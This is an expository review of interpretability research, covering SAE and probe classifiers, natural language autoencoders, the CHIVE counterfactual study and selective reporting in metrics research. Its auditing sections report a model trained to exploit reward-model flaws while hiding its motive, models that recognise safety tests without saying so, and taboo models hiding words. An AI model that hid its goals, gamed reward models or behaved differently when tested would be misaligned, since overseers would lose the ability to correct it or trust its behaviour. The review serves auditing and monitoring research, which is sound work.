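Internal signals have the clearest advantage on short factual claims whose wording gives no hint of whether they are true, as in SAPLMA's original test. Activations can also be more informative than asking the model whether its answer is true. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong, SAPLMA scored 0.75 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, compared with 0.68 for asking the model. But SAPLMA was trained on labeled examples, which asking the model doesn't require. Once trained, a probe also uses much less compute than methods that generate ten more answers.

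Activations are less useful for detecting false answers when the model answers from a document, because a reader can check the answer against the document. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared detectors on such tasks, including a new dataset with long documents and careful human labels. A basic language-model judge, which reads only the text, was competitive with popular specialised detectors. All the detectors had considerable room for improvement, and errors in the labels made detection worse.

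## Do interpretability tools help predict what a model will do?

Tools that read a language model's activations have rarely predicted its behaviour better than simpler methods. In 2025, two research groups found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seldom beat ordinary probes. In 2026, a third group gave AI agents three tools and found that none helped them predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt. But one of these tools has helped agents discover a motive that researchers had trained a model to hide. The tools may be more useful when the conversation doesn't show the cause of a behaviour.

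### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

An SAE can rebuild activations accurately and still have no practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests and published their negative results on the Alignment Forum. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to ignore quirks of the training data, and so work better than an ordinary probe when the prompts changed.

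The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. It also included harmful text paired with a harmless instruction, such as putting the text in capitals.

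A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature did worse, even after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat data. Using five or more features closed most of the gap. But these classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar prompts and worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

No method could meaningfully beat a baseline of 0.999, but the size of the SAE's shortfall is still informative. A linear probe trained on activations that the SAE had rebuilt scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones. The SAE had evidently lost some of the information that the probe needed.

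The comparison slightly understated the SAE's usefulness, because the researchers had also used it to clean the data. Through an SAE feature for question marks, they found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this difference and similar ones, which probably made the linear probe more reliable on new prompts.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods, all applied directly to Gemma 2 9B's activations. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

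To measure how much an SAE adds to other methods, the researchers imagined a user who tries every method on validation data, picks the best and then applies it to test data. They compared the user's test score with and without the SAE among the options. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both datasets, while the SAE scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. The user would pick the SAE and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression.

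With plenty of balanced data, the user would have picked an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs didn't help when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. They also didn't beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

On eight datasets with altered test prompts, SAEs often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

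Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAEs on one dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest a weak baseline may explain. In their tests, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used just the last token of each prompt. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE could use the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too. These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 datasets, and with so few wins the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

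SAEs did help the researchers find faults in datasets. One feature, which responded mainly to punctuation, distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But the researchers also found this fault with logistic regression, by running it on other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

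### Describing activations in English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of features with a short written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
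2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the second to reduce its errors.

Before this training, both copies learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This teaches the first copy to write readable English. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance in activations.

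As with SAEs, accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description only has to identify the activation. If the first copy always wrote "a poem about rain" when a customer was angry, the second could learn that the phrase meant anger. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that first learned from implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as normal ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

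Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But the descriptions often contained false details about the text. The researchers recommend reading them for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether NLAs and two other tools help to explain behaviour that nobody had planted. The true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so they tested predictions instead. If an explanation is right, it should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour and measures the effects of edits:

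1. Collect 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and write a yes-or-no question to detect it.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 responses to each version and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weak cases.

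In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the claims in between. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. Keeping the removed claims didn't change the conclusions.

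An AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the claim and the transcript (the prompt and Gemma's response). In the other conditions, it could also call one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- The NLA describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
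- The SAE lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with a description of each feature.

The table gives AUROCs for three different models in the role of the agent.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
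| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's much worse. The researchers also found no benefit when they replaced Gemma with Qwen3-8B, varied the number of tool calls, or had another model spend a night trying to improve the agent's instructions. They had little reason to want this result, since three of the four had helped develop NLAs and Karvonen had led the work that introduced activation oracles.

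### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did change Claude's answers. The NLA made Claude less likely to predict that an edit would matter, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Some of the changes were sensible. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention this limitation, and the agent correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake even if the prompt required the chatbot to reply in natural language.

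In another case, a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. With these descriptions, the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would probably make no difference. Without the NLA, it had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

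Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. They had a language model check the NLA's descriptions for 479 true claims. Only three claims (0.6%) had any description stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour.

Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The clues alone had an AUROC of 0.60, so they contained some information. But the transcript alone had an AUROC of 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the clues raised this by only 0.001.

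The activations may not contain the information needed to predict how a model would respond to a different prompt, because they come from the prompt it received. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the causal information is missing from the activations or present in a form that current tools can't extract. Qwen3-8B improved a lot when they trained it to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen did equally well, so there was no sign that Qwen was using special access to its own workings.

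In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar limit. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. A judge used an NLA's description to decide whether the square had caused Qwen's error. Changes to the NLA's design improved most other test results but not this one, and training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't help either. This is consistent with the information being missing from Qwen's activations, but the NLA may instead have left it out of its descriptions, because NLA training rewards only reconstruction.

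The CHIVE result applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because an agent could use one to approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

### Finding a hidden motive

NLAs did better in an auditing test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Researchers first trained it on fake documents about an Oxford study of 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them without revealing why. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

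Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of audits. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The relative gain is large, but most audits still failed. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect these behaviours to the motive behind them.

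The advantage depended on what else the agents could use. When they could search the pretraining data, which included the fake documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA helped when they could search all the training data, apparently because they spent most of their time searching the wrong part.

Two choices may have favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the motive, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was justified because the old rules gave such evidence too little credit, but it would mostly help agents with tools that provide it.

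The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it's also unclear whether it learned about the fake study from its inherited weights or from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that methods of this kind can do well on some benchmarks without the target model's activations. Giving the same NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku would help separate the two sources. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it does to anyone who treats the description as a reading of the model's current state.

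### Planted secrets and visible causes

The positive and negative results differ mainly in where the cause of the behavior lies. In the auditing test, the conversation might contain only a request for an omelette recipe, so a description that mentions reward-model bias stands out. In CHIVE, the cause is a feature of the prompt. The agent can already read it and has to work out which of many visible features matters, so a tool that lists those features again helps little.

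Other experiments with planted secrets fit this pattern. Researchers have trained "taboo" models to hide a particular word, and Karvonen and colleagues note that a good way to find the word is to look for active concepts that don't appear in the conversation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues recovered the hidden word from most such models by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only for secrets instilled by fine-tuning.

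Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training on one secret can leave strong traces throughout a model's activations. Finding them therefore doesn't show that the tools will reveal a motive that arises by accident in ordinary training.

CHIVE's behaviours may also be unrepresentative in their complexity. Karvonen and colleagues say in their summary of the study that most were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas safety audits deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes is not encouraging for more sophisticated ones, although a model might represent a plan to deceive more distinctly than the cause of a mistake.

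Auditors also use these tools to find out what a model believes but may never mention. Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, makes this argument in a comment on its forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. A model might avoid causing harm only because it has recognised a safety test. Researchers could check this by making the test more realistic, but that is very difficult when the harm is, for example, killing someone. Marks considers CHIVE a fair test and its result a reason to trust the tools less, but he doesn't think it tests the strongest case for them.

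The best evidence for this use concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the NLA's descriptions indicated it. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was below 1% on ordinary user conversations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

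These results show that the NLA responds to something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, which would produce the same results even if the model had no belief about being tested. Asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation would be a useful baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might also work, but warn that a deceptive model could lie.

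Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs help to find explanations that nobody has thought of. They took four cases in which an NLA had helped to explain odd behaviour and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the right cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, and one of the four findings, that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, had been public since 2025. Researchers would also still have to work out which guess was right.

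### A weak tool or an easy task?

When a simple baseline matches or beats an interpretability tool, the tool may be poor or the task may not have needed it. The DeepMind results led to a public argument about this. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether SAEs find the right features. On this view, a strong baseline mostly shows that interpretability has fewer uses than hoped. Marks also counts a linear probe as an ordinary classifier unless researchers use it to understand the model.

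One of the DeepMind researchers replied that SAEs should be useful on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The researcher would have accepted a slightly lower score, but thought a clear gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The team lost confidence in SAEs partly because several other applications had also failed and because SAEs had known faults, such as missing features.

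Both sides are partly right about the harmful-intent test. The probe's near-perfect score shows that the task was easy for anyone with labelled data. But the SAE lost useful information, and that is a fault in the tool even when the task is easy.

CHIVE is less likely to have been too easy, because the transcript-only agent's AUROC was 0.81, well below a perfect 1.0. The highest achievable score is unknown, though, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

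The strength of the baseline also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents, so the NLA seemed to reveal knowledge that Qwen couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the documents, did much better than Qwen did with either source. A company auditing a small model can use a stronger one as the reader. When it audits its most capable model, it may have no stronger one to use, and an NLA could then add more than it did in CHIVE.

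## How does selective reporting make a weak metric look strong?

A researcher who tries many versions of a metric and publishes only the best one can report a strong correlation even if every version is useless. The same thing can happen across a whole field if many groups each test one metric and only the groups that find a strong correlation publish. Surveys of other fields suggest that both problems are common. No study appears to have measured either problem in interpretability research, and the evidence there is indirect. Readers often can't detect these problems from published results alone.

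### From many trials to one paper

Suppose a researcher suspects that well-trained networks spread their activity evenly across units. To test this, they must choose a formula for evenness, a layer, a set of models, a correlation statistic and a baseline. With four formulas, ten layers, three sets of models, two statistics and two baselines, they could get 4 × 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 480 results. A paper usually reports only a few. The researcher also decides whether to write the paper, and reviewers decide whether to accept it.

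Statisticians call this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom". *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) points out that neither theory nor practical guidance usually identifies the best choice. The flexibility does harm when the choice depends on the results, which can happen without any dishonesty. If the correlation is weak in layer 10, the researcher may sincerely conclude that the relevant computation happens later and try layer 15. If the correlation in layer 10 had been strong, they would have stopped there. Gelman and Loken call this a "garden of forking paths", and *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) cites their argument that implicit decisions can mislead as much as deliberate ones.

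In 1979, Rosenthal described unpublished results as sitting in a "file drawer". Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study of social-science experiments in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results, those that showed no clear effect. Much of the selection therefore happens before researchers submit a paper to a journal. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes unpublished results in machine learning to both reluctant authors and selective journals, and notes that their contributions are hard to separate.

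Some studies described earlier made choices of this kind openly, so readers can allow for them. Azaria and Mitchell reported the accuracy of whichever layer did best on the test topics, and Martin and colleagues left out architectures where their metric had the wrong correlation.

Changing one detail of a test can change which method scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared methods for making saliency maps. A standard test replaces the pixels that a map highlights and measures how quickly the classifier loses confidence. Lower scores are better. When the researchers replaced pixels in handwritten digits with random noise, the method LRP came last of three, with a score of 25.2 against 20.2 for the best, Saliency. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP came first, with 19.3 against 23.0 for Saliency. Both replacements are common, so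 researchers could use either in a paper without raising questions.

Circuit discovery, which looks for the connections in a network that produce a particular behaviour, leaves even more room for selective reporting. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) pre-registered a test of 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, with every setting taken from a published implementation. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a usable circuit, 48% located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. A researcher who favoured either answer could have found thousands of defensible analyses to support it. Drawing a different random sample of prompts made almost no difference, so a result can look stable across samples and still depend on the other settings.

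The study covers one model and one task, and it counts every combination equally, including some that few researchers would pick. Circuits of the same size also agreed more often than random ones did. Mahale measured how much freedom researchers have, which doesn't show how often they exploit it.

### The best of 100 useless metrics

Imagine that someone computes 100 independent metrics on 20 models, and that none of the metrics has any relation to accuracy. The Fisher transformation gives an estimate of how high the best correlation will be:

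z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For pure noise, z roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. With 20 models, the standard deviation is 1/√17, or 0.243.
2. Among 100 independent draws from a normal distribution, the one furthest from zero is about 2.75 standard deviations away on average. The largest z is therefore about 2.75 × 0.243 = 0.67.
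3. Converting back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) gives a correlation of about 0.58.

A single useless metric tested on 20 models would have an average absolute correlation of only about 0.19, and would reach 0.58 about seven times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.007). Anyone who saw only the best of the 100 metrics could reasonably find it convincing. To keep the chance of any false success among the 100 below 5%, the researcher would have to require a correlation of about 0.7. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that corrections for multiple tests are standard in genomics and neuroscience but have received less attention in interpretability.

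Predicting the direction of the correlation in advance lowers the best result only to about 0.54. Using 100 models instead of 20 would lower it much more, to an average of about 0.27 for the best of the 100 metrics.

Real metrics are rarely independent. Fifty variants of the weight norm would give similar correlations, so picking the best of them would inflate the result much less than picking the best of fifty unrelated metrics. The same is true of the 480 analyses above.

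Selective reporting also makes a metric with some value look stronger than it is. If a metric's true correlation with accuracy is 0.3 and a researcher tests it on ten separate sets of 20 models, the highest of the ten correlations will be about 0.59.

### How many positive findings are true?

The share of false findings also depends on how many of the proposed metrics were valid. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) summarises Ioannidis's 2005 argument that many published findings will be false under plausible assumptions about the prior odds, the researchers' flexibility and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real effect).

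Suppose researchers propose 1,000 metrics, of which 10% are useful. Their tests have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The table compares testing one version of each metric with testing five independent versions of each useless metric and keeping the best.

| | One version | Five versions of each useless metric |
|---|---|---|
| Real metrics that pass | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Useless metrics that pass | 45 of 900 | 204 of 900 |
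| Share of passing metrics that are real | 64% | 28% |

The chance that at least one of five useless versions passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, which gives the 204 useless metrics that pass. Researchers don't know which metrics are useless, so they would presumably try five versions of the real ones too. If those versions were also independent, nearly all 100 real metrics would pass, and about 33% of the passing metrics would be real.

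A power of 80% is high for a small study. A study of 20 models reaches it only if the true correlation is at least about 0.59. If the real metrics have a true correlation of 0.3, power is only about 25%, and the share of passing metrics that are real falls to 35% with one version and 11% with five.

The file drawer doesn't change these percentages, because it removes only failures. But when each metric has only one version, it leaves out 875 failures that would have shown readers how rarely such metrics work.

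The calculation is more useful if a positive finding means that the metric improved on a baseline. If "real" meant only that a metric correlates with the target behaviour, many metrics would qualify just because they and the behaviour both depend on network size or training time. Complete reporting wouldn't expose that problem.

### Evidence from other fields

The most detailed evidence in machine learning comes from research on fluids. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. They found 82 that compared speed or the amount of computation with a standard numerical method. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method and four reported doing worse.

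McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. A fair comparison had to use an efficient standard method. It also had to match the methods on accuracy or running time, because a standard method also runs faster when its user accepts a less accurate answer. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. When they repeated ten studies with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. In one case, a method reported to be a thousand times faster than the standard method was ten times slower.

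Many of these weak baselines were probably honest mistakes, since choosing the best numerical method takes expertise that machine-learning researchers may lack. But three papers reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger one in the results or appendix, which is hard to explain by a lack of expertise.

To look for selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Only 8% mentioned relative efficiency in the abstract, and 12% mentioned it anywhere in the paper. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 80% stated that advantage in the abstract.

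This contrast exaggerates the effect of selective reporting, because the 76 papers had to compare efficiency to be included in the review. The slowness may also have seemed too well known to mention in the 60 papers that left it out. Even so, 12% is low for papers that compared their accuracy with that of standard methods. In a broader random sample, 220 of the 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of reporting bias but not proof, and they don't claim that the findings extend beyond fluids.

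Other sciences have similar rates of positive results. Lee cites a study of over 4,600 papers in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. In psychology, 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome.

Testing ideas that are likely to be true can raise the share of positive results, but even if every idea were true, that share couldn't exceed the average power of the tests, apart from chance variation. A rate of 96% therefore requires either extremely powerful studies or some selection. The gap between that rate and the 44% in Registered Reports may overstate the selection, because researchers might use Registered Reports for their riskier ideas.

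Outsiders can rarely see discarded results, but the leaderboard Chatbot Arena gave a partial view. It ranks language models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

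Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these margins are 95% intervals, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 20 points on average from luck alone.

The actual gains are unknown because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the final scores of other companies' private versions. Their simulations don't establish the size of the gains either, since in one place the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions and in another about 50 points for twenty. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

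*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) found no evidence of selective reporting in one test. Across 1,122 comparisons between AI methods and alternatives, papers were no more likely to report computing costs when the AI method performed better (p = 0.81). This doesn't directly test the original concern, that authors leave out costs when they are high, because it related cost reporting to performance rather than to the size of the cost. It also can't detect unpublished comparisons.

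### The evidence within interpretability

No published study appears to measure how many results interpretability researchers leave out. One of the closest audits, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), examined ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims rather than for omitted results. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that almost all published results across machine learning are positive.

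*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of the kinds of results that selective reporting might leave out. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how two models of gene activity arrange genes internally, and the paper reports the failures as well as the successes. Of the 111 hypotheses that fitted a single topic, about 27 gave positive results, 21 were inconclusive and 63 were clearly negative. Fewer than 15 survived the strictest control.

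A paper containing only the 27 successes would have looked much stronger. In one part of the project, the system tried 19 ways of matching individual genes between the two models. One reached a rank correlation of 0.73 and passed its controls in two of three tissues. When the system repeated the test with different random seeds, only 2 of 9 checks passed. Reported without the other 18 attempts and the repeat, the 0.73 correlation would have looked like a respectable finding.

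The survival rate of roughly 10% matches the share of real metrics assumed in the calculation above, but it only weakly supports that assumption. The AI system built on its earlier successes, and hypotheses about genes may succeed more or less often than metrics of model health.

Beyond this record, the case for suspecting selective reporting rests on inference from other fields and on metrics that did worse when other researchers retested them. For example, some scores for untrained networks did well on one popular benchmark but not on others. But errors, weak baselines and flawed benchmarks can also make a metric look better than it is. The table shows how researchers could tell these causes apart.

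| Cause | What should expose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | The same analysis gives a weaker result on new models or data | The gene-matching result, if Kendiukhov had reported it alone |
| Honest error | A corrected analysis of the same data gives a different result | The impossible average tau printed for weighted alpha |
| Weak baseline | A better baseline removes the lead, but the metric's own score stays the same | SAE classifiers, which won less often once the baselines could use the whole prompt |
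| Flawed benchmark | Better labels or data lower the metric's score | EigenScore, which did worse under a judge's labels |

Honest error may be common. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated interpretability research by running its code and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of tasks. Many came from mundane problems, such as errors in loading a model or setting up the software. Failures appeared in code written by both people and AI agents.

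The causes can also overlap. If a researcher tries two baselines and reports only the weaker one, outsiders see a weak baseline and can't tell that the researcher left out a stronger one. Differences in method can also make results hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too inconsistent to compare.

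SAE classifiers beat ordinary baselines on Gemma models in one study but seldom did in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accept that the baseline matters, but similarly warn against blaming the whole disagreement on it until researchers have matched the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

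### Why published results can hide selection

A careful review of a paper may not reveal selective reporting, because each step can be reasonable by itself. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) demonstrated this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* with AI agents that analysed social and medical data. The researchers gave each agent an opinion, such as "immigration reduces support for the welfare state", but told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

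Agents with opposing opinions about immigration reported effects of immigration on welfare attitudes that differed by 0.020 on average, or 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The agents' results were almost the same in the first round of ten models, then diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The choice of a final model widened the gap further. The gap was still 0.008 when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes.

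An AI reviewer passed 86% of the agents' reports, finding no major methodological errors in them. Human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 by majority vote. The experts often disagreed, so a pass doesn't guarantee a good analysis. But the AI reviewer passed reports from both sides at similar rates, so this kind of review wouldn't have removed the selection.

Benchmark papers have the same problem. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, point out that readers can't check whether researchers made their choices before or after seeing the results. They re-examined a comparison of 13 prediction methods on 18 cancer datasets, considering eight subsets of the data, two performance measures and four ways of filling in missing results. These options alone allow 64 versions of the study.

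Statisticians also look for signs of selection in large collections of published t-statistics. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 usually count as significant. If researchers try again only when their first result falls short of this threshold, the histogram of published values will have a jump there. But *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2026) proves that some other kinds of selection leave no trace in the histogram.

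In one example, true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and every researcher runs two tests and reports the larger result. Each published value is then the true effect plus the larger of two normal errors. In a second field, with no selective reporting, the true effects are distributed like the larger of two normal errors, and the errors are normal. Published values in both fields are the sum of the same two distributions, so their histograms are identical. No test of the histogram can distinguish the fields, although true effects average zero in the first and about 0.56 standard errors in the second.

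In another of Faridani's examples, every true effect is zero, but researchers report standard errors half the correct size. About 33% of results will be significant instead of 5%, and the histogram will match that of a field with honest reporting and many real effects. Researchers could easily make a similar mistake with internal metrics by counting four nearly identical checkpoints from each training run as separate models, which would roughly halve the reported standard errors.

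Faridani's own test found distortions in 19,155 t-statistics from leading economics journals but none in 17,680 from large medical trials. The medical result is reassuring, but it can't rule out the undetectable kinds of selection. Papers on internal metrics would be harder to check because they tend to report a few correlations or AUROCs instead of large sets of comparable t-statistics.

### Selective refutations

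Selection can also make a useful metric look worthless. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, say that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and they praise a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, for running a "debunking challenge". Such events can help balance a one-sided literature, but they also give researchers a reason to look for failures.

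If a metric's true correlation with accuracy is 0.5, a test on 20 models has about a 62% chance of finding a significant correlation. A sceptic who tests five separate sets of 20 models therefore has about a 91% chance of getting at least one non-significant result, and could publish only that result as evidence that the metric fails. Similarly, the AI agents told to doubt that social media harms teenagers' mental health reported smaller effects than those told to believe it, although both groups analysed the same data.

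Some of the critical papers described earlier, such as those by Janiak and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, led with their most striking figures. Both also give fuller results, so readers can see that the typical findings were less dramatic.

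## What test could show that a proposed metric is wrong?

A test can show that a metric is wrong only if some possible result would count against the metric, and researchers should name that result before they see the data. For most proposed metrics, the most informative test is whether the metric beats the best low-compute baseline by a fixed margin on network families that were not used to design it. Researchers also need controls to show that the test would have detected a metric that works, because otherwise a failure may only mean that the test was poor.

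### Making a hypothesis refutable

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. A vivid picture of what a unit responds to can feel like an explanation even if the unit isn't important to the network. The paper recommends stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute, distrusting pictures that seem obviously right, measuring effects instead of inspecting examples, and checking that explanations actually help people.

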